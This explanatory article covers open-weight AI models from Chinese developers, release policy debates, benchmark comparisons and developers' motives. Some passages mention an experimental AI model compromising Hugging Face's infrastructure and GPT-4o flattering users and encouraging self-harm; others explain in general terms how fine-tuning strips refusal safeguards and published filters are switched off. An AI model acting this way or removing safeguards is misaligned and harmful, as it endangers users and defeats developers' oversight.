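# Open-weight AI models from Chinese developers and proposals to discourage their release

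## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Since early 2025, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published many of the strongest open-weight models. The leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their best models over the internet and keep the weights on servers they control. Some officials and researchers want governments to discourage the Chinese releases. They worry that a downloaded model works without supervision and might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also have a commercial and strategic concern that American companies will come to depend on Chinese technology. Opponents respond that open weights support research, competition and security work.

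A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, in which the weights are the multipliers. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that publishes its weights gives away the main product of that spending.

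### One request, with and without a provider

A user who wants help finding exploitable flaws in server software could be a security engineer doing ordinary work or someone preparing a break-in.

To use a closed model, a user opens an account, and the provider may check their identity. The user's requests go to the provider's servers through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets other software send requests. A filter there may block a request. If it doesn't, the model may still decline, because the developer trained it to refuse certain kinds of help, and another filter can check the answer before the user sees it. The provider can search its logs for suspicious patterns and suspend the account. It can also tighten the filters later or withdraw the model, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) notes.

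These controls act often enough to show up in test results. In the model card for Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from July 2026, Moonshot AI reported results for closed rivals on its own set of 80 programming tasks, some related to cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered its cyber guard on 10, and the older GPT-5.5 refused three.

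With a downloaded model, the same user gets the files from a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, loads them onto a machine and types the request. The developer has no account to suspend and does not learn of the request. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever runs the model can trivially switch them off. The only safeguard in the weights themselves is the model's trained tendency to refuse, and the user can weaken that too by training the model further. Whether developers can make this tendency durable is an open research problem.

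Lawful users can also benefit from the absence of these controls. After an experimental OpenAI model compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure in 2026, Hugging Face wanted an AI model's help with the forensic analysis. Hosted models blocked this work, so the company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems, according to preliminary accounts in the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* (2026). A more routine reason for hospitals and banks to run a model themselves is to avoid sending confidential records to anyone else.

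### Open weights, open source and licences

People often call these models "open source", which overstates what the developers publish. Open-source software comes with its source code and with permission to use, change and share it for any purpose. Most developers of open-weight models keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. Bengio and colleagues rank the ways of releasing a model from closed to open. Google's Flamingo, which nobody outside the company could use, is at the closed end. Next are models available only through an app, an API, or an API that also permits some further training, followed by models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, also came with data and code, under some restrictions on use.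 A fully open model has no such restrictions. The programmer Willison (2026) observed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot AI consistently writes "open weight" and makes no claim to open source.

A company can also publish some of its models and hold back the rest. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019, while its main business remained closed models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (2026) reports that several American developers do this. The published models are usually smaller or older than the ones for sale, but they can come close to them in some fields. In OpenAI's tests before the release, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a measure of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

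Published weights come with a licence, which is easier to enforce against some users than others. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model free of charge, with two main conditions. A company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both. According to the blog Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds the revenue threshold. Moonshot can enforce these terms against a cloud company because the company advertises what it sells and has assets that a court can reach.

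Bans on harmful use are hard to enforce because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies of the model. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the model, a case cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Restrictions on who may download a model are also hard to enforce. Meta tried them with the first LLaMA in March 2023, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) treats that release as a demonstration of the difficulty.

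### Hosting, fine-tuning and distillation

Hosting means running a model on a server, for oneself or for customers. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between hosting on a user's own hardware, on rented general-purpose cloud computers, and through dedicated services that run the model and sell access to it. By default, the original developer sees none of this traffic. A dedicated host, though, knows which models it runs and can restore some of the controls of a closed service, including accounts, logs and terms of use. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison counted seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The data sent to a hosted model also need not go to the country where the model was developed. Airbnb uses a few Chinese models and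 says that it runs them only through approved American service providers, which keep the data separate.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. It costs far less than the original training because the model already has its general abilities. Companies use it to adapt a model to legal drafting or medical notes, and researchers use it to improve a model's command of a minority language. Fine-tuning a model on examples of complying with requests it would otherwise refuse can remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models altered in this way, so a user who wants one doesn't have to do the training. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken safeguards by accident. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning through their APIs and face a similar problem, but they decide which methods to allow and can stop offering them.

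In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers to many questions and trains another, usually weaker, model to produce similar answers. The method needs only the answers, so keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent it. The provider of a closed model can try to detect the mass questioning and cut off the account, but anyone who has downloaded an open model can question it without limit. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Restrictions on distillation can cover Chinese models too. Databricks, an American company that hosts Moonshot's Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them to build or distil a competitor.

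### Why publication cannot be undone, and who can run the result

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Hugging Face could delete its copy, which would stop many casual users, but people who had already downloaded the files would still have them and could share them, through peer-to-peer networks if necessary. A developer can also publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but cannot make anyone install it.

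Possession of the files is not quite the same as the ability to run them. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores most of them in a compact format of 4 bits each, and a byte has 8 bits, so the weights need roughly

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, because the format adds scaling factors and some parts of the model keep greater precision. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold nearly all of this in fast memory at once. A good laptop with 32 gigabytes has about a fiftieth of that. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights, and only 16 of them work on any given token, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time. This reduces computation but does little to reduce the memory needed, since the next token may need different experts.

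The model therefore runs on groups of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used in AI data centres. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" in a single machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200s. Hyperstack, which rents out such machines, ran it on 32 of the still older H100s at $64 an hour. A month of continuous use at that price would cost about $46,000.

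Anyone can run a small open-weight model, and some work on a phone, but a person at home cannot run the largest ones. A university, a medium-sized company or a criminal group with some money could afford to run Kimi K3 for a few days. They would also need the skill to set it up and, unless they owned the machines, would have to rent them from a cloud company.

### Marginal risk

Much of the argument over release turns on a comparison that Kapoor and colleagues set out in 2024. A model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but if a search engine already finds the same information, publishing the model has added little. They called the added part the marginal risk: the risk to society from open models beyond what closed models and older technologies already create. Their framework has six steps:

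1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In their two worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for fake sexual images of real people and low for automated searches for software flaws. People had long made such images with Photoshop and face-swapping tools, but open image models let non-experts easily make them of a chosen victim, and run on ordinary computers where no provider can intervene. In the case of software flaws, attackers already had capable tools, and defenders could use the new ones too. That second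 judgement was about the models of early 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic strictly limited the release of its Mythos model after warning that it was adept at finding such flaws, so the judgement can't be assumed to hold for newer models. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven existing studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete, which they said did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an added risk.

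The result depends heavily on the point of comparison. A model no more capable than one already in circulation has almost no marginal risk, even if the earlier model was dangerous. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can accumulate: if each release raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, ten releases would raise it by about 63 per cent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) objects that a comparison on the day of release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users may later strip the safeguards or fine-tune the model for new purposes. Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their framework as a complete rule for deciding on release. It has no step for weighing the risk against the benefits of publication, and it does not cover unforeseen dangers.

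### Curbing use and curbing publication

Proposals to discourage Chinese open-weight models aim to reduce the use of these models within a country and to stop developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models. People debating them often treat these two aims as one.

Most of the American measures under discussion in 2026 concern the use of Chinese models. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), Reuters reported in November that officials were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The Decoder listed earlier options in *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* (2026), including security warnings, procurement rules and legal liability for American companies that host the models. Such measures could make a bank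 or an airline choose another supplier, but the files would remain on the internet, available in every other country and to anyone in the United States willing to download them quietly.

Curbing publication means changing the developer's decision before it releases the files. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model openly only once there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks, and otherwise restrict access or withhold it. That standard would apply equally to American and Chinese models. To impose it on Moonshot or DeepSeek, a foreign government would have to influence a company outside its jurisdiction or persuade Beijing to act. Placing a Chinese developer on a sanctions list, another option The Decoder described, would deter American customers and might also make the developer reconsider what it publishes.

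A proposal's aim determines which arguments are relevant. If the aim is to keep American companies from becoming dependent on Chinese suppliers, it is enough for American use to fall, even if the weights stay public. But which model Airbnb uses for customer service has no bearing on whether a terrorist could use a downloaded model to make a pathogen.

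## How far the strongest open-weight models come from China

Most of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and in early December 2026 the highest-scoring one was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. American and European companies publish weights too, and Amazon came closer to the lead on 1 December with Ergo. Chinese developers also lead in downloads from Hugging Face, though the size of that lead depends on which downloads one counts. Researchers in China account for much of the use of Chinese models in scientific research.

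### How the lead passed from Meta to Chinese companies

Meta helped popularise open-weight language models by releasing Llama in 2023, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. DeepSeek drew attention to Chinese models in January 2025 with R1, which had a reputation for matching the best American models at lower cost, according to Choo, a reporter for the South Korean site DigitalToday. During 2025 Alibaba's Qwen replaced Llama as the default choice for many tasks, including running a model on one's own computer. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls this "the end of Llama". Meta turned to closed models with its newer Muse family, although it has published the weights of one version, Muse Spark Open.

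The lead then moved between Chinese companies. In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking overtook DeepSeek V3.2 as the best open model for programming, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Z.ai's GLM-4.7 led the open models in a general ranking from early 2026, with 42 points to 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By the end of April, models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot led, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers.

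Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Three days after the launch, the company had to stop accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. K3 was much larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion weights) or GLM-5.2 (753 billion). It came third on Artificial Analysis's general index and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. In Moonshot's own tests, it was generally ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5. K3 was expensive for an open model. Artificial Analysis put its cost at $0.94 per test task, close to the $1.04 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04.

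*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls that summer more important than the excitement over R1. It claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

Developers outside China have also kept releasing open-weight models. OpenAI has gpt-oss, Google has Gemma and Nvidia has Nemotron. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes Nemotron as a bet that customisable models will sell more Nvidia chips. Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in early November, the same week that Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to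 PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

### Scores on the same tests

Artificial Analysis published version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, programming, science, and general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Index v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 58 |
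| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | closed | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | open from 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | open | 32 |

On the day of publication, nobody outside Moonshot could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best downloadable models scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Moonshot's release eight days later raised the best downloadable score to 46, so one company's decision closed more than half of the 26-point gap to the leader.

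The closed models then moved ahead again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis still gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 after a minor revision of the index, a gap of 19 points. Fable 5.2 reaches 65 only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, it ties with other leading closed models at 62, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

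The gap also depends on the choice of tests. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and 12 behind on version 5, for which Artificial Analysis replaced several tests. Private questions or answers, which are harder to train on, now account for 60 per cent of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worst, relative to the leaders, on difficult expert questions (37 per cent against 68) and computer-based scientific research tasks (34 against 63). But it had the highest score of any model, 67 per cent, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two programming tests. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so the drop from Kimi K3's 57 in July to its successor's 46 in October does not mean that the successor is worse.

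Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with open models from China, France and the United States. The scores on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work, come from an independent public leaderboard. Amazon ran nearly all of the other tests itself.

| Model | Developer | Office work (AutomationBench-AA) | Programming (DeepSWE) | Science (Terminal-Bench-Science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 73.3 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
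| Ergo | Amazon, US | 70.0 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 62.2 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 57.8 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 49.7 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 45.6 | 67.3 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 69.5 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | OpenAI, US | 68.5 | 71.2 | 67.9 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open models on all three tests, and Ergo is second. Both score slightly above the two closed models in office work and programming, but far below them in science. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6 on a set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon chose those tasks and was announcing a product, so that result needs independent confirmation. Interconnects had suggested, based on gpt-oss, that the United States might have the smartest open models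 again in 2026, but Ergo has only narrowed the gap.

The Chinese models rank lower when users judge them. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings, put the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, in 22nd place overall in the last week of November. It had 1,488 points, against 1,527 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means the stronger model wins about 56 per cent of direct comparisons, a smaller difference than the rank suggests.

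### Downloads and hosted use

Published figures for the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads range from about 17 to about 44 per cent, largely because they count different things. The lowest figure, cited by Choo, comes from researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. Of all model downloads in the year to August 2025, they attributed 17.1 per cent to Chinese models and 15.86 per cent to American ones. About two-thirds were therefore attributed to neither country. Many models on the site come from individuals or from groups spread over several countries.

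The preprint *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives China a much higher share because it covers popular new models. In that group, China had 44.2 per cent of downloads and the United States 27.9 per cent, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. By this count, China's lead over the United States is 58 per cent instead of 8, perhaps because older American models still attract many downloads.

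Hugging Face (2026) gave a third figure in the spring, reporting that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads. It also attributed about half of all downloads to developers without a clear home country. If both figures covered the same downloads, less than a tenth would remain for the United States and everyone else, so the 41 per cent, like the 44 per cent, probably refers to a narrower group of models.

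None of these shares is a good measure of how widely the largest models are used. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads ever made on Hugging Face, and no model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. A small model can collect millions of downloads if a program fetches it automatically every day, while a cloud company may download Kimi K3 once and then serve thousands of customers.

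Chinese models also lead on other measures. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) studied about 1,500 open models, combining downloads with performance, the number of modified versions and the share of hosted use. It found that Chinese models overtook Western ones in the summer of 2025 and have widened their lead since. According to Choo, Hugging Face users have published more modified versions of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, chose Qwen over Llama as the basis for its latest model for the region.

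Hosted use is usually measured in tokens. Axios reported that in the week of Kimi K3's launch, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight models from Chinese developers: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. However, OpenRouter serves developers who want to switch easily between models and who may be unusually sensitive to price. Its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Token counts also favour cheap models, because customers can afford to use more of them, and they do not measure revenue.

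Open models have a large market beyond OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March 2026. The two figures date from different months, and the Fireworks figure includes models from every country.

### Use in scientific papers

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the text of 21 million articles for the names of language models to find out which ones scientists choose for their research. Many names are ambiguous ("Gemini" is also a constellation), so he trained a classifier to check that each passage was about the model. A second classifier checked that the researchers had used the model and not just mentioned it, and a third removed statements about using AI to help write the article. That left 157,446 papers published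 between January 2023 and June 2026.

Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from papers that used several. Using a single family is clearer evidence of what researchers prefer, because a paper that compares models will include many of them anyway.

In the single-family papers, GPT's share fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families reached 44.0 per cent, and Chinese models made up about 60 per cent of that use. Qwen appeared in 22.0 per cent of the papers, compared with 8.6 per cent for Llama, 3.0 per cent for DeepSeek, 0.8 per cent for Mistral and 0.7 per cent for gpt-oss. Kimi appeared in 0.1 per cent, partly because of the time needed to write and publish a paper. In papers that used several families, Qwen appeared almost as often as GPT, in 62.1 per cent against 64.6. The Chinese lead in science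 thus depends largely on one company, Alibaba, which has withheld the weights of its newest flagship model.

Dunivin then looked at where the authors worked, using the 48,129 single-family papers for which he knew the country of the first or last author. He estimated the probability of each choice in 2026, adjusting for research field. Papers with a Chinese institution had a 37.1 per cent probability of using a Chinese open-weight model and a 15.0 per cent probability of using another open-weight model. For papers with no visible link to China, the figures were 9.2 and 18.5 per cent. Scientists outside China were still about twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese open-weight model as a Chinese one, although the Chinese share had grown from 0.3 per cent in 2023.

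Dunivin could identify a country for 82 per cent of the papers that used closed models but only 66 per cent of those that used open ones, so these estimates under-represent open models. He also cannot tell why researchers chose a model. But if they chose Qwen because its weights are open, one would expect researchers in China to use more of the other open models too, and they do not. Dunivin concludes that science is moving towards particular suppliers rather than towards openness in general.

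### How many months behind closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. It uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 and Ergo was 175.

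The lag grows after a release until a better open model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Ergo was 177 days behind. On this measure, the best open model would be about three months further behind if no Chinese weights were available. That estimate depends on a single American model, Ergo, which was two days old. The calculation also leaves out unreleased models, so the lag behind the best model inside a closed laboratory may be longer.

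Other estimates of the general lag are similar. The research organisation Epoch AI put it at about four months in May 2026, and a Mozilla report gave the same figure in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The trend is less certain. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index to reach zero on that date, but did not trust the result. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate tests, the average lag stayed just under five months for the whole period. The rapid progress on the Intelligence Index came largely from programming.

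In July 2026, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios. His estimate was about China as a whole, not open-weight models, and his company competes with the Chinese developers.

Neither the general lag nor the cyber lag can be used to estimate the lag in biology. The general indexes reward office work and programming, where the open models are strongest, and the results above show how much the gap varies by subject. In cyber tests, a model can try an attack on a computer and get immediate feedback on whether it worked. Making a pathogen also requires physical laboratory work, and a model's programming skill does not show how well it can guide a person through that work.

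Open models may lag closed ones by more or less in biology than in other fields. A developer might remove hazardous biology from the training data, which would leave its model further behind in biology than in programming. But gpt-oss-120b came close to OpenAI's best closed model in the company's own biology test. Estimating the lag in biology would require giving open and closed models the same biological tasks.

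## Why Chinese developers release weights

In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) of the Takshashila Institution in India estimate that training a leading open-weight model costs about $200 million. They give five possible reasons for releasing such a model for free: low training costs, national prestige, an attack on American companies' revenue, China's ability to absorb losses, and later sales of infrastructure. Company founders and other analysts also point to recruitment, a shortage of chips and foreign customers' distrust.

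By the time a company decides whether to publish a model, it has already paid for the training, so the decision depends on how many sales it would lose by publishing and what it would gain in return. These losses and gains differ among Alibaba, which rents out servers; DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; and Moonshot, a start-up that mainly sells access to its own models.

### Cheap training and shared work

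The simplest explanation is that Chinese companies spend relatively little on training their models, so they give away less than it seems when they release the weights. DeepSeek reported that R1 cost $294,000 to train on 512 Nvidia chips, though this covers only the last stage of training, which started from an existing DeepSeek model. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, says that Chinese developers spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American companies. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute the savings to efficient model designs and distillation.

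A company that trains models cheaply can afford to publish the weights, but it could also keep them and earn a larger profit on each sale, so low costs don't explain why it would want to publish.

A related argument is that Chinese laboratories save money by building on each other's work. Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* cites Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica's point that the closed American laboratories each pay separately for much the same work. Chinese companies can start from published weights, training software and tools. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) gives two examples: DeepSeek made a smaller version of R1 from Alibaba's Qwen, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built a popular video-captioning model on Qwen.

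But a company can use its rivals' models without publishing its own. ByteDance, for example, keeps its main Doubao models closed. Interconnected suggests that academic habits partly explain why other companies publish theirs. Researchers publish by default, and ties between universities and companies are especially close in China. Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder studied, requires researchers to spend time working in companies to advance their careers. This explanation fits DeepSeek better than Moonshot or Z.ai, which both kept their main models closed in 2024.

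### Reputation and recruitment

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing, and its engineers gained the satisfaction of seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

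People often cite this interview as evidence that DeepSeek publishes to recruit, but that reading depends partly on the translation. In Fortune (2025), Liang says that giving back "attracts talent", while in ChinaTalk's vaguer version he says it gives a company a "cultural attraction". In both versions, he is describing what makes DeepSeek an appealing place to work.

Liang could say that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing because it did not depend on sales; his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything. That changed in May 2026, when DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, according to The Low Down. The round raised 50 billion yuan, 40 per cent of it from Liang. A transcript of his meeting with investors later leaked, although Liang has not confirmed that it is genuine. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that, in the transcript, he says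 DeepSeek will probably keep its most advanced models open and that this is compatible with making money.

DeepSeek's sales give some support to that claim. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek's largest source of revenue is business customers, who pay for the API although they could download the same models for free. Liang spoke of earning a few hundred million dollars from them in 2026. Running a large model is difficult and expensive, so a developer can release the weights and still sell access to the model.

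Publicity matters more to a little-known company. Luong reports that widely downloaded models helped Moonshot and MiniMax attract engineers, investors and customers. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Publicity alone does not explain why DeepSeek, which is already famous, continues to release weights.

### The follower's strategy

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was sceptical of open release before his company adopted it. In March 2024, he told an interviewer that closed models would be better in the end because they attract more talent and capital. He said that if he had a leading model, publishing it "would very likely be irrational", though companies that had fallen behind might publish theirs to cause disruption. The computer scientist Li Hang, quoted by ChinaTalk, attributes a similar view to Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive: the best company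 will not publish, nor will the second-best if it wants to compete for first place, but the third and fourth might.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 in 2025. When the same interviewer asked Yang that August whether this was out of belief or a market manoeuvre, he said it was both. He did not think publishing the weights helped improve the base model, but it brought in customers. A start-up could, for example, train a specialised legal assistant on top of K2. According to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), by March 2026 he saw another benefit in that makers of computer hardware were using open models to demonstrate their products' performance.

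The strategy works because a follower has less to lose than a leader. If few customers would pay for its closed model, it loses few sales by releasing the weights. The release can also hurt the leaders, since OpenAI and Anthropic cannot charge as much when a free model is good enough for most work. Kotasthane and colleagues note that lower prices would also leave the American companies with less money to develop their next models.

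A single company has less reason to release weights to hurt the market leader than to find customers. Moonshot bears the whole cost of giving Kimi K3 away, but all of OpenAI's competitors benefit if OpenAI has to cut its prices. Kotasthane and colleagues acknowledge that American companies can still charge a premium. Kimi K3 cost nearly as much per test task as GPT-5.6 Sol, so Moonshot barely undercut OpenAI.

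If Yang's reasoning from 2024 is right, Chinese companies should publish less as they approach the lead. So far, Alibaba has withheld the weights of its newest flagship, but Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro when no other downloadable model came close to it. Moonshot's models still trail the best American ones, so the company has not yet faced the choice Yang described.

### Sales of cloud services

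Alibaba can profit from a free model because it also rents out the servers customers run it on. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in 2025 that open source "will drive demand for AI" and so increase the need for computing. The following year he said that companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from open source, unlike companies such as Alibaba and Google, which sell everything from servers to finished applications.

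Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this growth to developers who run the free Qwen models on Alibaba's paid servers. The revenue figure does not show how many such customers there were. Developers can also run Qwen on Amazon's servers, which earns Alibaba nothing.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press reports of a dispute within Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish all the weights and management cared more about API revenue. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API.

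Cloud sales are a good explanation for much of what Alibaba does, but not for the Chinese industry as a whole. If Tsai's argument applied across the industry, companies with cloud businesses would release their weights and specialised model developers would not. ByteDance has a cloud business but keeps its main models closed. DeepSeek and Moonshot release weights without having a large cloud business, and Liang said in 2024 that providing cloud services was not DeepSeek's main goal.

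### Subsidies and price wars

Kotasthane and colleagues also argue that Chinese companies can afford losses that would ruin competitors elsewhere. Capital controls keep household savings in state-owned banks, which gives the government cheap money for industries it favours. Provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of cloud computing for training models. Luong writes that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and that the government subsidises customers' access to models, partly because Chinese consumers are reluctant to pay for software.

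Cheap money drew in many competitors, as it had in solar panels and electric cars. By early 2026, China's internet regulator had registered 820 language models. According to the Takshashila account, competition among so many companies pushes prices towards zero, and releasing weights openly becomes the normal way to survive.

A company can charge little or nothing for a model without releasing its weights. DeepSeek started a price war in May 2024 with its V2 model, which cost one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices too, but ByteDance and Baidu kept their main models closed.

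The price war does not show that DeepSeek relied on subsidies. Liang said that V2 made a small profit because its design made it cheaper to run. According to the leaked transcript, he also told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", although he had an obvious reason to reassure them about the company's finances.

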